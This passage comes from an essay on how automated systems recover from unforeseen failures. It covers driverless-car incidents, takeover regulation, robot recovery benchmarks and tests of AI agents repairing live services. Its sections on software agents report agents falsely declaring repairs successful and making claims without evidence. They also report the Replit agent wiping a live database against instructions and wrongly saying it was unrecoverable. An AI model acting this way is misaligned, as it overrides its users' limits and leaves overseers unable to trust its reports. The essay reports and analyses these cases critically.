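Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

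The operator, who was the fallback in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

A person crossing a road is an ordinary hazard for a human driver, so the crash isn't evidence that people handle novel failures better. But it confirms Bainbridge's warning about vigilance. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did.

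### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the next lane and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. According to Exponent, the car could not have predicted the first collision.

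The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph as it moved towards the side of the road, Smart Cities Dive reports. Luu writes, in notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, that the car had stopped after the collision before it dragged her. She had fallen out of view of the car's laser detection system. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and its fallback after a side impact was to pull out of traffic.

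Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it was disastrous when a person was under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as trying to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". But no single rule is right after every collision, so the car has to determine what it has hit, and the collision may have hidden the evidence.

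A human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact either. But after seeing a person disappear in front of the car, a driver would have had a strong reason to stay still and look. The software needed to keep track of the woman after it could no longer detect her, or at least to treat her disappearance as a reason not to move. Human drivers do not always behave well after a collision, though, and the driver who first hit her left the scene.

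Cruise also gave regulators an incomplete account. According to Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the events from the two outside reports, notes that Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its staff. Regulators cannot judge how well driverless cars recover if developers can leave out the worst part of a failed recovery.

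### San Francisco, 2025: a blackout and a queue

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses *remote assistance*. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request advice from a person elsewhere, who does not steer the car. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

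The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Signals began to fail. For several hours Waymo's cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
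| About 3:00 pm | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out. A stopped Waymo car delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car that was keeping a fire crew from a fire. Ten minutes later one dispatcher was still on hold. |
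| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars peaked. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

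The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. We cannot divide the stops by the crossings to get a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The cars' recovery rate was excellent if "safe state" means only that a car hit nothing, but worse if it also requires leaving room for an ambulance.

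A human driver could have checked for other traffic and crossed the intersection, as drivers all over the city were doing, and could have moved aside when an ambulance approached. To move an empty car, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If that fails, they may have to drive the car themselves.

### Why a stopped car can be dangerous

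Stopping is a good fallback when the car can reach a place where it will not be hit or block anyone. It also gives a remote agent time to help. But a stop in a traffic lane can hold up an emergency vehicle or lead to a rear-end collision, and on a flooded road the water may keep rising. For these reasons Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, argues that simply pausing in traffic should not count as a safe fallback.

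The danger also grows with the number of cars. Other cars can drive around one stopped car, but during the blackout, according to Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. A fallback designed for each car separately does not address cars blocking each other.

Later incidents had different causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations "they have no script to handle". But news reports select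 for failures, just as collections of famous flights select for rescues, so they rarely cover cars that meet something strange and drive around it without trouble.

### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistance is cheap because one person can serve many cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

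Suppose agents are normally helping 40 cars at any moment. If the cars need help independently of each other, this number typically varies by about its square root, roughly 6, so 70 agents would almost always be enough. But a blackout gives many cars the same problem at once. If one in eight of the 829 cars in the affected area had asked for help at the same moment, those cars alone would have needed 104 agents.

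A company that guaranteed an immediate answer in every emergency would need almost as many agents as cars, which would remove the saving. The European study of single-pilot airliners found a similar problem with pilots on the ground. The alternative is to reduce how often cars need help. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it could now inform the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

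Those changes should help in the next blackout, which is no longer a novel failure for Waymo, but a different event could still overwhelm the agents. Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo's cars could cross dark intersections, but the company kept them in service for almost an hour after requests began to overwhelm its agents.

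The company's emergency line failed as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At the hearing, a city supervisor contrasted that call with the 30-second limit in a new state law, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Remote help also depends on a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake or fire. Remote help that needs the mobile network is least dependable in those disasters. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

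Outsiders cannot yet tell how much driverless cars rely on people. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from them, but Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. Remote assistants can therefore cause errors as well as correct them.

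### Waymo's crash record

The strongest argument for removing the driver is that driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Counting crashes regardless of who was at fault, Waymo compares its total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

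| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated by treating Waymo's crashes as random, independent events (a Poisson distribution) and the human rate as exact. Treating the human rate as exact is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Given these intervals, chance is very unlikely to explain the differences, even for serious injuries, where Waymo had only three crashes.

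Other objections concern what the numbers compare.

- *Unreported crashes.* Waymo raises the human figure for "any reported injury" because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number falls from 1,024 to about 696, but Waymo's reduction is still 74%.
- *The type of road.* The comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) also reports criticism that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge from the data.
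- *Deaths.* Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.
- *The human drivers.* The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many older cars. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo addressed the second point. Compared with recent models, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

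Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. None of these objections seems enough to explain a difference of around 80%. The results are good evidence that Waymo's whole system, including its remote agents, injures fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where it operates.

Waymo's crash figures are much weaker evidence about recovery, because most of the benefit comes from preventing ordinary crashes. At intersections, for example, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to an expected 169. These include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but the published figures don't list those separately. The comparison also counts only crashes that involve contact with a Waymo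 car, so it leaves out the patient who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance.

A car can therefore recover worse from rare events and still hurt fewer people. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected. Its stranded cars would have had to cause about as much harm in other ways, such as by delaying ambulances, to cancel that benefit. The city recorded three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department on the day of the blackout. Even if a delay badly harmed a patient, it would take many such days to outweigh the benefit.

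However, the harm from rare events may come all at once. If an earthquake stranded hundreds of cars on the routes that ambulances and fire engines needed, the harm from a single day could outweigh the benefit of years of safer driving. Waymo's record cannot rule this out because it does not include a major earthquake in a city with a large driverless fleet.

The record also does not cover every place where the cars have driven, and excellent results on city streets did not show how they would respond to a police roadblock on a freeway. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company also recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where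 a person directs traffic.

### Ten seconds to take over

Some automated cars still have a driver who may look away from the road but must take over on request. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets rules for such cars on motorways. It originally covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The United States does not apply this regulation.

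When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before beginning its fallback, usually a controlled stop. It may begin sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to keep driving safely for that distance after the prompt.

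Studies suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the controls. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But in a non-urgent simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), takeover times for 26 drivers ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Their median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading.

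Drivers can also take the wheel before they are ready to drive. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. The ten-second rule therefore suits a planned handover on a clear road better than a confusing failure. As on Air France 447, a person can have control of a vehicle before understanding what is wrong with it.

### The competent driver in road law

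Regulation 157 also contains a model of a competent human driver, which helps determine which collisions the automated system should be able to avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g.

If v is the speed in metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is approximately

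1.15v + (0.6v − 0.5) + (v − 2.3)² / 15.2.

The three parts cover the driver's reaction, the build-up of braking and full braking. The stopping distance is about 42 metres from 60 km/h and about 138 metres from 130 km/h. The model was meant for motorway traffic, but it gives a rough idea of what an attentive driver could have done in Tempe. At 45 mph, this driver would stop in about 55 metres and so would need to notice the danger 2.8 seconds before impact. Uber's radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

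Britain uses a broader standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The Act became law in May 2024, and as of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

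The first of these aims is a higher standard than beating the average driver, since the average includes careless and drunk drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo says this is why it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers. Instead, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the original crashes involved human drivers, they could not include failures that only a driverless car would have.

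The UN has also prepared wider rules for automated driving, which would cover cars with no driver. Its working group on automated vehicles approved drafts in January 2026 and sent them to WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations, which was scheduled to vote on them in June. The drafts likewise use a competent and careful driver as the standard. Manufacturers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the manufacturer and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to keep reporting on how the system performs in service.

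None of these standards directly tests recovery from an unforeseen failure. Regulation 157 requires systems to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which excludes unforeseeable ones. Its tests can vary the speed or distance of a vehicle that cuts in, but the manufacturer knows in advance that a vehicle will cut in. Britain's standard is broad enough to include novel failures, since a careful and competent driver would try to deal with them. But like aviation's test of an equivalent level of safety, it does not specify how to measure whether a system meets the standard in the rarest cases.

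The UN drafts come closest, because a safety case could include evidence about unfamiliar situations, and reports from service would reveal failures nobody had predicted. But those reports come only after a failure on a public road. Waymo's confirmation checks would have looked like a sensible precaution in a safety case written before the blackout, unless someone had asked what would happen if hundreds of cars needed an answer at once.

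## Robots and software agents facing unfamiliar failures

Researchers can make robots and software agents fail thousands of times and count how often they recover, because a dropped cube or a broken test server has only minor consequences. Robotaxi developers can't black out a city to see how their vehicles respond.

To test robots, researchers usually start the run in a failed state, for example with an object already dropped. To test software agents, they usually inject a fault, such as a wrong setting, into a working system. In both cases, they count the runs that end well without human help. Most of these tests require the machine to finish its original task, which is harder than reaching a safe state, so an airliner that diverted to another airport would count as a failure.

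### Robots that start in a failed state

Many robots learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts a program, called a *policy*, until the robot responds to similar camera images with similar movements. If every demonstration went well, the policy has no examples of what to do after a mistake. A small slip can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

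*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real robots with four tabletop tasks: putting a brush in a cup, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. Each policy ran 20 times per task from normal starts and 20 times from failed states, so each percentage in the table covers 80 runs.

| Training examples | Finished from a normal start | Finished from a failed start |
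|---|---|---|
| 50 successful robot runs | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 successes by human hands | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 successful robot runs, plus 300 recoveries by human hands | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 successful robot runs and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 recoveries by human hands, simply mixed in | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same examples, with the full EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

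The full method uses videos of people correcting failures with their own hands, which the researchers could collect about ten times as fast as robot recoveries. A hand moves differently from a gripper, so the robot learns only the timing and size of the correction from people, and learns the direction and grip from its own examples. Another part of the policy estimates whether something has gone wrong and applies the correction only if so.

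The most useful result is that extra successful examples improved normal performance but left recovery at zero, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. The 85% figure applies more narrowly, because Ge and colleagues varied the failed starts but drew them from the same kinds of failure as the recovery examples.

In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the objects instead. Their robot packed a toolbox, sorted vegetables and threw away soda cans. Its main policy stayed fixed, while a second model checked images for failures. When it detected a failure in its catalogue, the system ran a corrective policy that the researchers had trained for that failure in simulation.

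The researchers then replaced a pumpkin with a tomato, a cable with tape, and the usual cans with taller ones. Over 20 trials per task, the main policy alone succeeded 10% of the time (6 of 60 trials) and the whole system 53.3% of the time (32 of 60).

The objects were unfamiliar, but the system, like NASA's thrust-only autopilot, recovers from failures that its designers had already identified. If the second model encounters a failure outside the catalogue, the system calls no corrective policy and the main policy continues alone. Hu and colleagues also have to reproduce a failure in simulation before they can train a correction for it.

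### How FailPoint-X separates old failures from new ones

A robot might do well on a recovery test by repeating corrections it practised on the same failures. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in five steps, all in simulation.

1. They took one trained policy and let it attempt 10 families of tasks at five levels of difficulty. Before collecting any failures, they assigned each run's random seed, the number that fixes its chance details, to either a training group or a held-out group.
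2. They kept 245 training failures and 384 held-out ones. The policy had produced all of them by itself, for example by dropping an object or missing a grasp.
3. An annotator marked the interval in which each failure began. For nearly all the training failures, a human operator took control at 10 different moments in that interval and tried to finish the task.
4. They trained the policy further on the operator's successful recoveries.
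5. They restarted the policy from the middle of each held-out interval, three times per failure, with no human help.

The main comparison covers the 240 held-out failures at the three easier levels, or 720 runs per policy. The policy trained on recoveries finished 51.9% of the runs within one minute, compared with 22.5% for a policy that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Extra training alone had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the recovery examples.

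The failures were "held-out" only in the sense that the robot had never encountered those particular ones. It had trained on the same tasks and on other failures that arose in the same way.

The operator's results allow a rough comparison between the policy and a person. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and did about as well at the hardest levels as at the easiest, while the trained policy's success rate fell to 36.8% at the two hardest levels. The operator worked on the training failures and the policy on the held-out ones, but the two groups were split by random seed, so they should be similarly difficult. The operator had 90 seconds, and giving the policy the same time raised its success rate only from 51.9% to 54.0%. The operator also practised on each failure repeatedly, which an overseer facing a sudden failure could not do.

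After training on recoveries, the robot succeeded in only 14.0% of runs that started normally, down from 43.9%. A normal run can include a mistake and a recovery, so the robot had become worse at the whole job, at least within the one-minute limit. This was partly because it had copied the operator's slow movements and ran out of time. In EgoRecovery, performance from normal starts improved, so the loss is avoidable. But a developer could hide such a loss by publishing only the recovery rate.

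### When no learned recovery fits

A robot that can safely wait can also ask a person for help. In *Recova*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a model monitors the robot, identifies any failure and triggers a learned recovery if one exists. If there is none, or if it doesn't work, an operator demonstrates what to do. The demonstration then becomes training data, so the failure is no longer novel if it happens again.

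On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round of data collection to 0% in the fourth. This is good evidence that the robot learned from its failures. It may still need the operator, though, because a change in the objects or the room could cause failures that didn't occur in those four rounds.

The approach also depends on the machine noticing that something is unfamiliar. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, built a detector for a walking robot without using any examples of failure. They trained it on 30 hours of successful journeys. The system reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers and scores how far the list lies from the normal range. If s is the current score, μ the average score at that point in normal travel, and w a safety margin, the system treats the view as unfamiliar when

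s > μ + w.

The researchers set the margin, w, by measuring how far the score rises above average in normal travel. If 95% of normal stretches stay within w, about one in 20 will cause a false alarm.

The system then finds the part of the image that contributed most to the score. It turns the robot away from that part or backs it up along its earlier path. If several attempts fail, it stops and asks for help. With this system, the robot completed a difficult 300-metre indoor and outdoor route without intervention.

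InFeR comes closer than the other robot systems to handling a failure nobody prepared for, since it needs no catalogue. However, turning and backing up only help when the robot can move away from the problem. Wang and colleagues also chose the four kinds of failure they tested: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path, an obstacle that suddenly appears nearby, and a goal the robot cannot reach.

### Software agents that repair live services

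A software agent is a language model that can run commands and use other programs. Companies want agents to repair online services when they break, a job engineers call site reliability engineering. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 faults in working copies of a chat service, a business system and an online shop.

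Each agent had an hour. An agent passed if the service handled fresh traffic normally for three minutes after the agent finished, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent had not damaged data or changed anything outside its permitted scope. Over 3,000 trials, the best model at its best setting passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

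Agents often failed even after finding the remedy. They typically took the first correct action within about three minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials failed. In about half of the 672, the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy, for example because the fault had left duplicate records behind. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting again after fixing it. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

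Engineers may also face several faults at once. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 separate repair problems, and the best result was 78.5%, according to Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026). Their own test, *SRE-Marathon*, injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment. No method in the main runs repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed set of rules with no language model scored higher overall than all but one of the model-based methods.

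This was an alarm flood, and between 39% and 76% of the alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. As the faults accumulated, one agent went from about 4 incident reports per turn to about 36, while its repairs remained rare. The 2.4% figure is weak evidence about the best current agents, because the researchers used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not leading models, and each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes. Human engineers might also have repaired few of them in that time.

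### Engineers and agents on the same faults

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human experts. The researchers created 106 faults in live databases and counted a repair only if it worked and broke no safety rule. Human database administrators repaired 99 of the faults (93.4%), while the best automated system repaired 19 (17.9%).

Across 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults, repaired 19.6% and repaired 12.4% safely. Diagnosis was therefore the largest obstacle, but more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe.

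The gap is too large to dismiss. It may have narrowed since July 2026, because the systems tested included agents running on GPT-5.5, an older model than the best ones in Incident-Arena. The two tests use different faults, so we can't measure any narrowing by comparing their scores. The comparison also doesn't establish that people are better at novel failures. Chen and colleagues had a reference solution for each fault, and an experienced administrator may have recognised many of the faults from earlier work, which would be rule-based performance.

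### Failures that look like success

Many agents depend on outside tools, such as a booking system or a file store, and these tools can fail with or without an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected both kinds of failure in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a believable wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% probably includes some cases where the agent had not really detected the error. Telling the agents to check every result made no clear difference.

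Kraishan used older and smaller models, so the exact rates may be out of date, but the pattern matches what happened to pilots. Crews whose airspeed displays failed completely had a clearer signal than the crew of Air France 447, whose displays showed false but possible speeds.

Agents often recover easily once they know what is wrong. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a short hint naming the problem turned most failures into successes. Agents in Incident-Arena knew the fix and still failed, but their tasks were different. An agent can often get round a broken tool by trying again or choosing another, whereas a damaged service may need cleaning up after the original fault is gone. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) also notes that blindly retrying an action can duplicate it, as when an agent enters the same order twice.

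An agent can also hide a failure by reporting success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which a required tool has failed and measures how often agents make claims without evidence. Agents made far fewer such claims under a policy that tied their claims to evidence, and their responses remained useful. An overseer depends on an agent's reports, so a false one can prevent a recovery that was still possible.

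### The Replit database

A false report nearly had that effect in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

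The agent admitted deleting the data but told Lemkin that he could not restore it. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin's recovery took little ingenuity, because restoring a saved copy is the standard response to a deleted database. The failure was therefore not novel, and a simple automatic rule could have done the same. But if the agent had been working alone, its incorrect assessment might have made the loss permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This separation, like the valve McDonnell Douglas added to the DC-10, limits the damage without relying on anyone's skill.

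Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given incomplete instructions overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, so the risk is not confined to Replit. Companies used to have more time to catch such mistakes. DBmaestro's *Agentic Database DevOps* describes how developers, database administrators and approval boards each reviewed a change before it reached a live database, whereas an agent can act in seconds.

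### Flight emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on the kind of emergency that pilots train for. Its 73 emergencies, set in two light aircraft, included engine failures and electrical fires. The model read the instruments and set the switches while an imaginary colleague flew. It had no checklist, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. It passed only if it reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

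The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 72.6% of its runs. Yuan and colleagues ran each task three times, and the model passed all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. If every task had been equally difficult and every run independent, the expected share would have been only

0.726³ ≈ 38%.

The model reliably handled some emergencies and repeatedly failed at others. A single average hides this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which emergencies a machine may handle alone.

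In about two-thirds of failed runs across all models, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone. More worryingly, one model read an active electrical fire warning and then ended the task. In another run, the same model decided the warning was left over from a fire that had already gone out.

Models also gave plausible reasons for actions that the handbook ruled out. Several models made the same such mistakes in four groups of emergencies. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40% of the runs on those tasks, compared with 80% on a set of tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. This is a concern for novel failures, where a model would have no handbook and would have to depend on the same general reasoning.

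The main results compare the models only with one another, so they don't show whether a pilot would do better. Airline pilots also left out steps when Au had them respond from memory, though pilots would normally have the checklist to hand.

Agents were inconsistent in other software tests too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and that more capable models were not correspondingly more reliable. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task with no fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A drop in the success rate can therefore be attributed to an injected fault only if the rate falls well below that level. Only removing a tool clearly had this effect, reducing recovery to 39.9%.

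### Has any test used a failure nobody imagined?

A fault-injection test can include only failures that its designers thought of, but these can still be new to the machine and its developers if other people chose them. Incident-Arena partly meets this condition, because the people who wrote its faults did not train most or all of the models. But each fault had a known solution consisting of ordinary administrative steps, and the models' training data probably described many similar incidents.

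FailPoint-X avoids the problem differently, by letting the robot produce its own failures. Nobody designed these failures, but they fell into seven familiar types, such as collisions, missed grasps and drawers left open. Some software tests also produce unplanned failures, by connecting agents to live outside services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes one such test, MCP-Atlas, in which the services impose real usage limits and return data in unexpected formats. These failures are much milder than the loss of an aircraft's controls.

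The tests provide fairly strong evidence that, on known tasks, machines can learn to recover from failures similar to those in their training, sometimes in more than 80% of trials, and that they rarely do so without such training. In the software repair tests, even the best agents failed more than a fifth of the time. None of the tests measures the ability to find a new way of controlling a system after every prepared method has stopped working, which the crew of United 232 needed. Even a high score would therefore not show that a machine could manage without a person, though a low score is a good reason to keep a person involved.

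## People as overseers: the 1983 missile alarm and today's AI systems

Human oversight helps only if the overseer notices when the machine is wrong and can act on it. In the most famous example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Many people now do similar work on a smaller scale when they approve, watch or interrupt the work of AI agents, and researchers have begun to count how often they catch mistakes.

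### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer processed the satellites' signals and determined whether they showed a missile launch. That night it reported one launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which set off a "missile attack" warning. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, puts the total at five.

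The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The picture from the satellites' sensors, which they could also see, did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the higher command centre that he considered the alarm false.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws on Petrov's account of his reasons for doubting the alarm. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new, since the military had formally accepted it only nine months earlier. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles.

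These reasons amount to a rough calculation, although Petrov did not put numbers on it:

odds of a real attack ≈ (chance of an attack that night × chance that an attack would look like this) ÷ chance of a false alarm like this.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 100,000, that one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the system falsely reported five missiles one night in 1,000. The odds that the alarm was real would then be about 1 to 10,000. Even if international tension made an attack 100 times as likely, the odds would be about 1 to 100.

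Petrov told TIME in 2015 that he had thought the chances were 50-50 that the alarm was real, and that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. At those odds he could not have decided on the evidence alone, so he must also have weighed the consequences of reporting a false alarm as an attack against those of dismissing a real one.

An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the false alarm to reflected sunlight, which the system misidentified as the flames of missiles. The crew had found nothing wrong in their routine checks, so Petrov had to rely on what Rasmussen calls knowledge-based performance, reasoning from what he knew about the system and nuclear war.

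### How much depended on one officer

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. TIME wrote that Soviet leaders would have retaliated while the American missiles were still in the air. The Arms Control Association repeats Petrov's later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

Podvig's research contradicts both points. The computer's alarm appears to have gone up the whole chain of command automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. There were two more command centres between his and the General Staff, and Podvig thinks somebody would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway.

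The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. It expected enough of them to survive an attack that it could retaliate afterwards. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which allowed a launch order to reach the missile units, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig calls a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely", though he relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents are available.

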